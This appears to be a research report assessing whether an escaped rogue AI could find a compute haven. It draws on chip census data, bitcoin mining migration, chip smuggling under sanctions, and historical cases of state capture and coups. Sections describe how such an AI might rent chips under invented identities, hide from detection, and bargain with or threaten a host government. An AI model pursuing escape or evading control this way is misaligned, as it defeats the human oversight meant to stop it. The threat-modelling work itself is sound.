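*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, presents the first world map of AI chips for public hire. In October 2023, the researchers checked the websites of six large cloud providers and recorded each "cloud region", a group of linked data centres that customers can choose by location, and the Nvidia chips offered there. Only 39 countries had a cloud region, and 30 had one with AI chips. The researchers called the United States, China and 15 other countries the Compute North,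 because their regions offered chips suited to developing advanced models. Another 13 countries formed the Compute South, where the chips were better suited to running finished models. The rest of the world, including most poor countries and several rich ones, was the Compute Desert.

The same team's later census of nine providers found AI chips in 33 countries and none in about 160 others, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four of the 33 had hardware for training. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

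Those countries may still have some chips. The method shows which types of chip a region offers but not how many, as the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges, and it leaves out private clusters and smaller local firms. One expert told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that any advanced chips reaching China despite export controls were probably in private clusters, where they could go unnoticed. The census would miss a haven's chips in the same way. But public information about the Desert suggests the numbers are small. Cassava, an African technology company, arranged to buy hundreds of Nvidia chips for what the *Times* called one of Africa's most advanced data centres, whereas a 10 MW site would hold thousands.

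New capacity is mostly going to middle-income and rich countries. Six big providers opened 15 cloud regions in 2025, in countries such as Mexico, Malaysia, Chile and Belgium, according to S&P Global (2026). The Middle East and East Asia account for over 80% of the investment in government-backed AI projects tracked in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48% of them by investment. The US government could order those companies to cut off a customer even if the host government did nothing, so a haven would need an operator that the US government could not pressure.

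### How many copies could ten megawatts run?

An eight-chip server built around Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts use as a yardstick, draws about 10 kilowatts. If cooling and other overheads take a quarter of the 10 MW, the remaining 7.5 MW can power 750 servers, or 6,000 chips. Newer chips draw more power, and the planned sites in Epoch's table would use roughly 2–3 kilowatts per chip, including overheads. At that rate, the same site could power only 3,300–5,000 newer chips, although each does far more work.

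A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up 500 gigabytes if each parameter takes 4 bits, or half a byte. An H100 server has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model fits on one server, and the site could keep 750 copies loaded.

Each loaded copy can serve many agents at once, as long as there is room for each agent's working memory, a running record of the text it is processing. In a model designed to save memory, this record takes about 7 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens (word fragments), so 20 agents would fit on a server and 15,000 on the site. A less memory-efficient model might need several times as much per agent, which would reduce the total to a few thousand.

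Newer hardware would raise the number. In Epoch's model of this kind of work, one Nvidia GB300 chip does as much as eight H200s, the somewhat better successor to the H100. In a test with the model Kimi K3, however, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch's estimates. With 3,300–5,000 GB300s, the site could do the work of perhaps 13,000–40,000 H200s and might run 30,000–100,000 agents.

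Tens of thousands of competent agents working day and night could run a very large fraud operation, but they would be a small part of the world's AI workforce. All AI chips together needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so the site would use less than a thousandth of the total. The largest single AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 946 MW in September 2026, some 95 times as much as the site. Even Huawei, one of China's largest technology companies, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

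### Running a model and training one

Training a frontier model is much harder than running one. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for training. If the site's 6,000 chips reach 40% of that on average, they do

6,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 7.6 × 10^25 operations a year

California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the site would need about 16 months to perform that many. Epoch estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about five times as many. The site would need over six years for that, or three to five with newer chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. At that pace, a site that started with a hundredth of the leader's capacity and did not expand would have about a six-hundredth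 two years later.

A haven of this size would therefore almost certainly run a model that somebody else had trained, either open-weight or stolen. It could still adapt that model, since further training on a narrow set of skills takes a small fraction of the original computation. If a rogue AI already had good weights, the site's inability to train models that rival the newest ones would become a problem only gradually, as defenders' AIs improved.

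Governments have begun to pay attention to clusters much smaller than the example site. An American rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The example site has eight times as many.

### How fast bitcoin miners moved

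Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that compete to earn new coins by adding transactions to the currency's public record. Electricity is their main running cost, so they go where it is cheap. When China banned them in 2021, they had to move thousands of megawatts of equipment quickly. Their migration is the closest thing to an experiment in how fast computing can move between countries.

China hosted about three-quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining in September 2019, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates miners' locations from their internet addresses. After Chinese authorities ordered mines to close in May and June 2021, miners' worldwide computing rate roughly halved by early July, then recovered by the end of the year. Between April and August, the American share of mining rose from 17% to 35% and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%. The United States,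 which has effective police and courts, gained the most. This suggests that miners valued secure property as well as cheap power.

Officials in Kazakhstan estimated late in 2021 that registered miners were using about 600 MW and unregistered ones up to 1,200 MW, as much as 120 of the example sites would use. National electricity consumption grew by about 8% that year, compared with the usual 1–2%. The grid couldn't keep up, and parts of the country had power cuts. In January 2022 the grid operator cut off the registered miners, which were easiest to find. By March, the authorities had closed 106 illegal operations and seized about 67,000 machines. At 3 kilowatts each, those machines would use about 200 MW, a sixth of the highest estimate for unregistered mining. Investigators linked some of the sites to politically connected businessmen.

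Iran legalised cryptocurrency mining in 2019. In May 2021, after blackouts in major cities, President Hassan Rouhani banned it for four months and said that 85% of the country's mining was unlicensed. Some miners had put their machines in factories and mosques, which paid little for power. Ethiopia invited miners in, although only about half its people had electricity. By 2024, about two years after the invitation, miners there were using around 600 MW. The state power company, which earned foreign currency from them, later stopped accepting new ones because it was running out of capacity.

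Smaller and more disorderly places hosted miners too. Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia that only Russia and a few other states recognise, cut off 15 mining sites at the end of 2018 that together drew about 9 MW, nearly as much as the example site. Mining came back, and the region had rolling blackouts in the winter of 2020–21. Libya's central bank outlawed cryptocurrency dealings in 2018, but Cambridge's estimate that the country did about 0.6% of world mining in 2021 implies a power draw of 70 to 100 MW. Libyan households had long power cuts at the time. In June 2023, prosecutors announced the arrest of 50 Chinese nationals at a mining site in the city of Zliten.

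These cases weaken the argument that unreliable electricity would keep a rogue AI out of a fragile state. A tenant who pays an official or steals from the grid can get power while the neighbours go without. Governments cracked down when the grid was already failing or they had to respond to public anger, after the miners had been operating for months or years. A single 10 MW site would rarely cause a shortage large enough to provoke a crackdown, except in the smallest power systems.

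The strongest evidence that computing can be hidden in a capable state comes from China. Its share of Bitcoin mining fell to nearly zero in Cambridge's figures for July and August 2021, then jumped to about a fifth of the world total in September. Cambridge's researchers thought miners had probably kept operating in secret behind disguised internet addresses, then stopped bothering to hide. Machines using more than a thousand megawatts apparently kept running in a police state that had banned mining outright.

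An AI cluster would be harder to move than a bitcoin mine, mainly because its chips cost more and are harder to buy. A mining machine costs a few thousand dollars and draws about 3.5 kilowatts, so 10 MW of them costs around $10 million, while 10 MW of AI chips costs about $250 million. Chinese manufacturers sell mining machines worldwide, but the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. Weight is hardly an obstacle, because 750 AI servers weigh about 100 tonnes, roughly one cargo flight.

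Mining machines also tolerate poor conditions better. Each one works alone, needs little data and loses only time when the power fails, so a miner can switch off every evening when households need electricity. The eight chips in an AI server must work together, and an outage wipes the agents' working memory unless they have saved it elsewhere. Because AI chips are expensive, their owners lose far more money for every hour the machines are idle, but they are also less sensitive to the price of power. An AI site might make a profit running on diesel at a dollar a litre, which few bitcoin mines could do, and it would not appear in the national grid's records. Its generators and fuel deliveries would still be visible, and a fixed site that gives off 10 MW of heat is easy to find from the air and to bomb.

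## Can sanctioned states obtain the technology they are denied?

A 10 MW site in a fragile state would hold thousands of imported chips, and the countries that make them could refuse to sell. Governments have tried for years to keep advanced technology out of North Korea, Russia and Iran, and since 2022 the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China. All four countries have obtained some of what they were denied, though in very different quantities.

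### North Korea

The United Nations has sanctioned North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006. A Security Council resolution of December 2017 forbids member states to supply the country with machinery or electrical equipment, including computers and chips. Other resolutions ban most of its former exports, so the government is also short of foreign currency. It has replaced much of the lost income by stealing cryptocurrency.

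In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that the country stole just over $2 billion in 2025, bringing its total to $6.75 billion, according to PC Gamer's *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025* (2026). The first half of 2026 was quieter, with about $643 million stolen, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026). Then, on 29 October, hackers stole some $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest exchange. Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026) reports that the FBI named the same North Korean group as in the Bybit case, although President Trump said he did not know whether North Korea was responsible.

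*North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by TRM Labs, another tracing firm, dates $7.4 billion of that total to 2026. The remaining $5.4 billion for earlier years is well below Chainalysis's figure, so the totals depend on which thefts a firm attributes to North Korea.

The thieves can't spend all of this money. Some digital coins have an issuer, usually a company that promises to redeem them for dollars, and issuers can freeze coins they know to be stolen. Issuers and the council that oversees the Arbitrum network froze nearly $2.7 billion after the Binance theft. The thieves still held $2.4 billion in coins that have no issuer, by TRM's count. American courts had authorised the seizure or restraint of more than $1.2 billion by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI seizes $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026). Returning the money takes longer.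 In December, Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost* described the first repayment to Binance, which was $27.8 million, less than half a percent of the loss.

North Koreans also earn money abroad under false names. UN investigators estimated in 2024 that remote IT workers who hide their nationality bring in $250–600 million a year. In 2025, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 companies.

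Those investigators belonged to the UN's Panel of Experts, which had monitored the sanctions since 2009. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024, and the panel closed the next month. That October, eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its latest report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), relies on information from member governments and public sources. The team says it warned 35 countries before publishing. In a joint statement printed in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), the members estimate that labourers abroad earned the regime $450–800 million in 2025. At least 17 countries are suspected of hosting them, but nearly all the labourers are in China and Russia. Neither country belongs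 to the team, and both can veto new UN measures.

North Korea therefore seems to have enough money for a serious AI cluster. At $50,000 per chip with its supporting hardware, the $2.4 billion would buy 48,000 chips, or 24,000 at twice the normal price. At 2–3 kilowatts each, 24,000 chips would draw 50–70 MW, around 2% of the country's average electricity output. No public evidence suggests that it has such a cluster, and its known AI work is modest. A 2024 study by Hyuk Kim of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies found North Korean researchers applying machine learning to war games and reactor safety. State media reported in 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones. Microsoft and OpenAI said in 2024 that North Korean hackers had used OpenAI's models to research targets and draft messages.

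The gap between North Korea's money and its known hardware suggests that it is limited by supply. Nearly all its trade passes through China, where companies want the same chips. But outsiders see little of what happens inside North Korea, and a cluster of a few thousand chips could go unnoticed.

### Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and others stopped selling Russia advanced chips and many simpler electronic parts. China, India and Turkey did not join them. Russian imports of these goods fell sharply that spring but had largely recovered by the end of the year.

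The trade moved to new intermediaries. *Nikkei Asia* examined Russian customs records for the ten months after the invasion and found that about three-quarters of the large shipments labelled as American chips had come from Hong Kong or mainland China. Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan also jumped, particularly of goods that Russia could no longer buy directly. The KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics calculated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of goods used on the battlefield in January–October 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. Its imports of a wider group of components were down 29%.

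These figures are in dollars, and prices rose. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese sellers charged Russia about 87% more for export-controlled goods in 2024 than in 2021, while their prices to other countries rose by about 9%. If the prices of battlefield goods rose at the same rate as Russia's, a 10% fall in spending would mean Russia received about half as many. The sanctions may therefore have reduced the quantity much more than the dollar figures suggest, although Russia still made missiles and drones in large numbers.

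The same Russian customs records are a rare source of evidence on AI hardware. Before the invasion, Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, had built three supercomputers with about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips, equal to roughly 1,200 of the newer H100s. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. Each server has room for eight AI chips, so the shipments could have contained nearly 9,000 chips, about 50% more than the 10 MW site. The servers cost about $270,000 each, close to the price elsewhere, and arrived about 18 months after the H100 went on sale. One trader in a country that had not joined the sanctions could therefore have supplied, in five months, several times the capacity of Yandex's three supercomputers.

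Western governments keep adding to their lists of banned companies as the trade moves. In October 2026, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs* (Reddy, 2026) reported the European Union's largest sanctions package so far, covering 1,569 people and organisations, mostly in Russia's arms industry.

### Iran

The United States has banned nearly all trade with Iran since 1995, including the resale of most American technology from other countries. The Security Council lifted UN sanctions under the 2015 nuclear agreement, but they returned in September 2025.

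Sanctioned states still obtain ordinary chips. Ukrainian intelligence officers took apart an Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone that came down in 2022 and traced 40 of the 52 components they removed to 13 American companies. Many such parts are cheap and sold worldwide in large numbers, so sellers are unlikely to know where they end up. American prosecutors have repeatedly charged traders in Turkey, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates with buying on Iran's behalf.

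Large computers are harder to obtain. In 2021 Iran unveiled Simorgh, which it described as its most powerful supercomputer, capable of 0.56 petaflops (560 trillion precise calculations a second). The world's fastest machine had reached that speed by about 2008, some 13 years earlier. Two eight-chip H100 servers could roughly match Simorgh. Iran may have bought better hardware since without announcing it, but it hasn't demonstrated an AI cluster of even a thousand modern chips.

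Iran's isolation costs it money mainly by lowering the price of its oil. China bought more than 80% of Iran's seaborne oil exports in 2025, about 1.4 million barrels a day, according to the ship-tracking firm Kpler. Late that year the oil sold for $8–10 a barrel less than the international price, a discount that would cost Iran $4–5 billion a year. Iran also uses cryptocurrency to get around banks. The analysis firm Elliptic traced at least $507 million in dollar-pegged coins to Iran's central bank. The war with the United States and Israel in 2026 disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most of Iran's oil, so trade figures from that year reflect fighting as well as sanctions.

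### AI chips in China

China is the main test of controls on AI chips. The United States restricted exports of the most capable ones in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. CNAS (2023) then predicted that smugglers could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, and hoped enforcement could hold the number to tens or hundreds. Smuggling appears to have far exceeded that prediction. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about a tenth of the computing power for training that China acquired that year.

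Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025 and measures it in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. It makes two estimates, which should roughly agree because every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and sold. The estimate based on chips that reportedly left the legal supply chain is 530,000, and the one based on sellers and sales inside China is 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That central figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, comparable to what the American AI company xAI had at the time.

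The range is wide largely because the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists discover is unknown. Epoch's median guess is a quarter, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are not obviously good models for chip smuggling. Alleged cases alone total nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, but few have been proved in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

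Half of that alleged total comes from a single case. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They put the value of the diverted technology at about $2.5 billion. One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He had helped set up dummy servers to deceive a government inspector after the real ones had gone to China. The allegations against the other two, one of them a company co-founder, were still unproved then.

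Epoch converts the $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100 equivalents. If one operator ran them all together at the efficiency assumed for the 10 MW site, they could do the training computation for xAI's Grok 4 in about 100 days. But the indictment specifically places only $510 million worth of servers in China, about a fifth of the total, and those would take around 16 months.

Other prosecutions involve smaller sums and similar trade patterns. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a Californian technology company, who allegedly used false paperwork and shipped through third countries. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that the alleged route ran through Malaysia and Singapore, and that Taiwan had indicted nine people the month before over exports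 of a newer Nvidia chip. In a third American case, the Justice Department alleges that three people bought servers in the names of Thai companies. Most of these countries are ordinary trading partners with large, legitimate data centre industries, so shipments to them are unremarkable.

Smuggling raises the price of chips and causes some delay. Epoch reports that smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One broker arranged 2,400 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 each, when an H100 cost about half that. The delay is short. Prosecutors say diversion of Nvidia's B200 began in April 2025, within months of its release. A company making money from AI, or a state with strategic ambitions, can tolerate this premium.

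### Renting instead of smuggling

A Chinese company can also use chips that never enter China. Epoch leaves rented foreign computing out of its estimate because, as of April 2026, American rules generally permitted such rentals, subject to restrictions on certain users and purposes. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an Indonesian telecommunications company had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's newest chips and that a Shanghai start-up then used their computing power. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relays a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced chips and that some had leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia.

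The American licensing rule of November 2026 now covers larger deals of this kind, but it works only if someone knows who the customer is. A rogue AI would rent under a borrowed or invented identity, in smaller amounts from several providers, and it has no nationality for a supplier to check.

Access to rented chips is less secure than access to smuggled ones. Once a cloud company or its government identifies a tenant, it can end the service in minutes. The US government cannot switch off a server in Shanghai, though American legislators and think tanks have proposed ways to track a chip's location. An AI that rents chips must therefore keep its identity secret, while an AI with its own smuggled chips needs a host who will leave them alone.

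### How much computing could a haven get?

The evidence on AI computing varies enormously between the four countries.

| Country | AI computing obtained despite controls | Extra cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 290,000–1.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.5–2 times the normal price | Months |
| Russia | Perhaps 9,000 chips through India in 2024 | Little, on one set of shipments | About 18 months |
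| Iran | No large cluster known | Not known for AI chips | About 13 years for its best public machine in 2021 |
| North Korea | No large cluster known | Not known | Not known |

A leak of a few thousand chips is enough to fill the 10 MW site. The shipments to Russia would have filled it in one summer, and the buyer did not need to be a great power to arrange them. A rogue AI with money and a cooperative trading company in a neutral country might manage the same. Existing controls are therefore weak evidence that no haven could run tens of thousands of agents.

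Only China has received smuggled chips in the hundreds of thousands, and the conditions that allowed this would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Chinese law does not prohibit selling American chips that entered the country illegally, so dozens of dealers can advertise openly. The buyers are large companies with engineers, reliable electricity and billions of dollars to spend. China also trades so much with its neighbours that smugglers can hide thousands of servers among legitimate shipments. Libya and South Sudan have none of these advantages, and orders on this scale would stand out there. Other states would probably already be closely watching any government that could gather that many chips. The danger would then be that this government protects a rogue AI, and we can't learn much about that from smuggling data.

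Even with the smuggled chips, China had only a fraction of the AI compute that the United States had, so the Chinese figures do not prove that controls fail. It is uncertain how much of that difference comes from the controls, because American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway, and China has itself restricted some legal imports of American chips. But CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. Chinese developers still depended on foreign hardware, and would have been unlikely to pay double for it if they could have bought enough legally.

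The United States also spent little on enforcing its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible, spent about $55 million a year, while CNAS put the likely profits from just three smuggling cases at about $140 million. Governments that feared a rogue AI could spend many times more, and China might be among those refusing to supply the haven.

The prosecutions came late. According to prosecutors, the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023 and the Californian's shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, but the charges came in 2026. Investigators may have acted earlier without announcing it, for example by holding up later shipments, but the first servers could still have been running for two years or more before anyone was charged. A company that buys smuggled chips can use that time to train a model, and a rogue AI could use it to earn money and put copies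 of itself in other countries.

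## Would a government shelter a rogue AI, and could one be captured?

A rogue AI cannot use smuggled chips if the government of the country they reach switches them off. No government has yet had to decide publicly whether to shelter such a system, so the evidence consists of arguments about incentives and earlier cases in which governments protected rich or armed private groups, or were taken over by them.

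### What a host would gain and risk

A government might shelter a rogue AI for money. An AI that earns money could pay rent and bribes, and an isolated state short of foreign currency might not ask where the money came from. A state that feels threatened might want weapon designs, hackers or scientific help that richer countries refuse to provide. It might also think that holding the system would force its rivals to negotiate. The AI might also frighten the government, or one of its leaders, into agreeing.

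Sheltering a rogue AI would carry serious risks for the host. A system that nobody controls could attack the host, whose people and power stations would be the nearest targets. Stronger states might retaliate, as the United States did in 2001 when the Taliban would not give up al-Qaeda's leaders. The host would also need other countries to sell it spare chips and, usually, to process its payments in dollars, so they could hurt it badly without using force.

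Whoever signs the deal can get the benefits while the country bears most of these risks. A president who receives $50 million in a foreign account and expects to lose power within a year has little reason to care what the system does to his country five years later.

### Shulman's bargain

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman describes how an escaped AI might persuade a government to shelter it. The AI contacts the leaders of a country that lags in AI and is on bad terms with the leading powers. His example is North Korea, though he thinks Russia or China might also be approachable. The country supplies sites and workers, and the AI supplies technology that would let the country catch up, starting with things whose benefits the host can check at once. The AI also points out that if the host refuses, its rivals will pull further ahead or another government will accept. It could add threats,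 including threats to kill individual leaders whose movements it has learned by hacking.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, although he granted that the AI might pose as a criminal gang that needed servers. Shulman replied that the AI would have plausible arguments, such as that it was not hostile and that treating its host well would take few of its resources. He thought it could be at least as persuasive as the most successful human politicians, but conceded that people resist persuasion and that none of these tools is sure to work.

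Shulman supposes that his AI's technology might be worth as much as the planet, so it has a great deal to sell. A rogue AI at today's level could offer money, fraud and hacking, but North Korea already manages all of these without its help. A government can also run an open-weight model under its own control, so it would need a reason to prefer an AI that doesn't take orders.

Even if a host government and a rogue AI both want a deal, no court can enforce it. The host controls the electricity, and once the AI has put its weights on the host's machines, local engineers can copy them and try to retrain the copy to obey. But if the host lets the AI build its own power plant and hire its own guards, the host may lose the ability to switch it off. Each side would therefore like the other to commit first.

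Smugglers and other traders without courts often solve this problem by dealing in small instalments, so that neither side gains much by cheating. Shulman's checkable early benefits would work in the same way. Suppose the AI pays its host b a year, and each year there is a chance q that the arrangement will end anyway because of discovery, a coup or the AI's departure. Ignoring interest, the host can expect about b/q in total. If other governments offer a reward R for handing the system over, a host that cares only about money will betray it when

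R > b/q

If the payments are $100 million a year, with a 20% chance each year that they end, the reward has to exceed $500 million, which rich governments could easily afford. Instalments also stop working at the step that would make the AI independent of its host, because after that it has no need to keep paying. A careful government would refuse to take that step, but a desperate one, or one that did not recognise it, might agree.

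### What state capture means

An AI might instead gain influence over the people who make a government's decisions. In work for the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the economists Joel Hellman and Daniel Kaufmann distinguished two kinds of corruption. Their *State Capture in Transition* defines administrative corruption as paying officials to bend the application of existing rules, and state capture as paying them to shape the rules themselves. The distinction does not depend on the size of the bribe or the rank of the official.

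In 1999 researchers surveyed managers of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 formerly communist countries. The managers reported whether private payments to parliament, ministries, courts, the central bank or political parties had directly affected their businesses. Where capture was common, firms that made such payments grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were more than five times as likely to report that their property had become more secure. Where capture was rare, the payments seemed to bring few advantages. The figures are based on managers' own reports, and fast-growing firms may have had more to spend on officials.

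Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann found in *Seize the state, seize the day* that state capture was mainly a strategy of new firms. Large old firms had inherited connections to the state. New firms went directly to politicians to buy protection, such as secure property rights, that the state failed to give everybody. A rogue AI operating through a recently founded company would be in much the same position as these new firms.

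A rogue AI would need only administrative corruption to keep an inspector away from a warehouse, though this might last only until the inspector changed jobs. It would need state capture to get a decree that legalises the site and forbids the police to enter. Foreign governments would then face a lawful business under a sovereign's protection. Capture also occurs in rich countries, which have most of the chips. Kaufmann (2024), in *State Capture Matters*, constructed an index for 172 countries and found that rich ones do relatively worse on capture than on ordinary corruption.

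### Governments that outsiders bought or seized

Samuel Zemurray, an American banana planter, went much further than bribery in Honduras. He resented the taxes and land limits imposed by President Miguel Dávila, whose government had also given a rival company a rail concession that barred competing lines within 20 kilometres. He helped finance a failed invasion in 1908, according to the Library of Congress history in Country Studies. *The ousting of the president of Honduras, 1911* (Kinzer, 2016) describes a second attempt, in which Zemurray bought a surplus navy ship, filled it with rifles, and hired a well-known mercenary, Lee Christmas, to return the exiled former president Manuel Bonilla to power. According to Time's *United Fruit Obeys*, Zemurray told Bonilla he had spent all his money on him.

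Hundreds of men fought on each side at the port of La Ceiba in January 1911, and the rebels won. An American naval captain had seized their ship for breaking neutrality law, but he had also forbidden the government's troops to defend the town. Washington then banned further fighting, so Dávila could not use his army, and he resigned. Bonilla became president in 1912. He gave Zemurray some 20,000 hectares of land and duty-free imports, and let him raise a $500,000 loan in the government's name to repay himself for the revolution.

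In May 1978, the French mercenary Bob Denard needed only about 50 men to overthrow the president of the Comoros, an island state off East Africa. He had helped that president to power three years earlier. Denard restored the exiled former president, Ahmed Abdallah, and for 11 years his European officers commanded a presidential guard of several hundred men. South Africa, then under embargo, paid much of the cost and used the islands for trade. Denard left under French pressure in 1989, after Abdallah was shot dead in the palace. He returned in 1995 with about 30 men and seized another president, but some 600 French soldiers ended the coup within about a week.

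A similar plot to install an exiled opposition politician in oil-rich Equatorial Guinea failed in March 2004. South African intelligence had learned of the plan. Zimbabwean police seized a Boeing 727 with nearly 70 men aboard and arrested their leader, the former British officer Simon Mann, who had come to collect weapons. Police in Equatorial Guinea arrested an advance party of about 15. Mann spent more than five years in prison.

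Drug traffickers in Guinea-Bissau, a small West African country, left the government in place and paid its military officers. The country's national output was well below $1 billion a year in the mid-2000s, when large amounts of Latin American cocaine began to pass through. Twenty tonnes of cocaine, at a European wholesale price of about $50 million a tonne, would have been worth more than the country produced in a year. A former navy chief, José Américo Bubo Na Tchuto, offered to help undercover American informants bring in cocaine for a fee of $1 million a tonne. American agents lured him out to sea in 2013, and he went to prison in the United States. Military officers continued to dominate politics in Guinea-Bissau.

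The president of the Central African Republic invited the outsiders in. Russia sent 175 instructors in early 2018, most of them linked to the private military company Wagner. Their number grew to between one and two thousand, and in January 2021 they helped Rwandan troops and the national army stop a rebel advance on the capital. A Russian served as the president's national security adviser. A company tied to Wagner obtained the Ndassima gold mine, whose deposits American officials valued at more than $1 billion. The Russians stayed after Wagner's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in 2023, because the Russian state took over the arrangement.

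Money alone has sometimes bought a policy but has not reliably kept it in place. In 1975 American regulators exposed a deal in which United Brands, the successor to Zemurray's United Fruit, paid Honduras's president $1.25 million and promised another $1.25 million if he cut the tax on banana exports. Fellow officers removed him that April.

### The scam compounds of Myanmar and Cambodia

The closest existing parallel to an AI haven is the online scam industry in Cambodia and on Myanmar's borders, which runs on phones and internet connections. Since about 2017, criminal groups, mostly led by Chinese nationals, have built fortified compounds there. Their workers message strangers abroad, win their trust and persuade them to put money into fake cryptocurrency investments. *Behind the scenes of an abandoned cyber-scam compound* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that many of the workers are victims too.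 Recruiters promise them well-paid jobs, then take their passports and force them to work.

In 2024 the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress funds, estimated that the compounds bring in about $12.5 billion a year in Cambodia, equal to about 30% of national output, and about $15.3 billion in Myanmar, equal to nearly a quarter. Nobody can audit these estimates, and the percentages overstate the industry's share of each economy because much of the money does not stay in the country. But even a tenth of the revenue would buy a great deal of protection.

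In Myanmar, the protectors are armed groups that hold land along the Thai border. The best-known sites, Shwe Kokko and KK Park, grew up in territory held by the Karen Border Guard Force, a militia allied with the army and led by Saw Chit Thu. The Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA), which has a ceasefire with the army, leases land to other syndicates. In Cambodia, the protection reportedly came from within the state. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's report on stranded workers after Cambodia's crackdown* describes an industry of some 100,000 workers at 182 or more sites. The US Congress says senior politicians and relatives of the prime minister were among those who helped it grow.

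In February 2025, Thailand, which had long supplied the Myanmar compounds with electricity, cut off power, internet and fuel to several border areas. The syndicates switched to generators and to Starlink satellite internet. That October, SpaceX, which owns Starlink, said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres. Some syndicates later returned to cable. According to Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*, compounds in DKBA territory ran fibre lines from the nearby town of Myawaddy.

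Others moved into the jungle. Karen News' *Global Crime Syndicates Cast a Dark Shadow Over Myanmar's Sacred Mount Mulayit* (2026) describes compounds made of tents and air-conditioned shipping containers, out of mobile phone range. The compounds had smuggled Starlink dishes, solar panels and tens of thousands of gallons of generator fuel. A 10 MW computing site, however, would burn 30,000 gallons in less than two days.

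The raids in Myanmar seriously damaged one site, KK Park, where the Thai report *ส่อง..ฉ่วย(ชเว)โก๊กโก่-เคเคปาร์ค สิ้นสภาพศูนย์สแกมเมอร์เมียวดี?* from MGR Online counts at least 635 buildings destroyed by July 2026. The army has turned it into a closed garrison. At least 1,500 people swam across the border river to Thailand, and those who had advance warning moved their equipment out first. At Shwe Kokko, the army announced the demolition of dozens of buildings, but a resident quoted in Burma News International's *Myanmar junta claims it demolished nearly 60 cyber scam buildings* said that those buildings had long stood empty and that the army avoided the active ones. By September the site was growing again, according to an investigation by the Myanmar news outlet *The Irrawaddy*, cited in NOWnews' *緬甸KK園區拆了還沒完！外媒揭詐騙換地重組 社群平台公開招人*.

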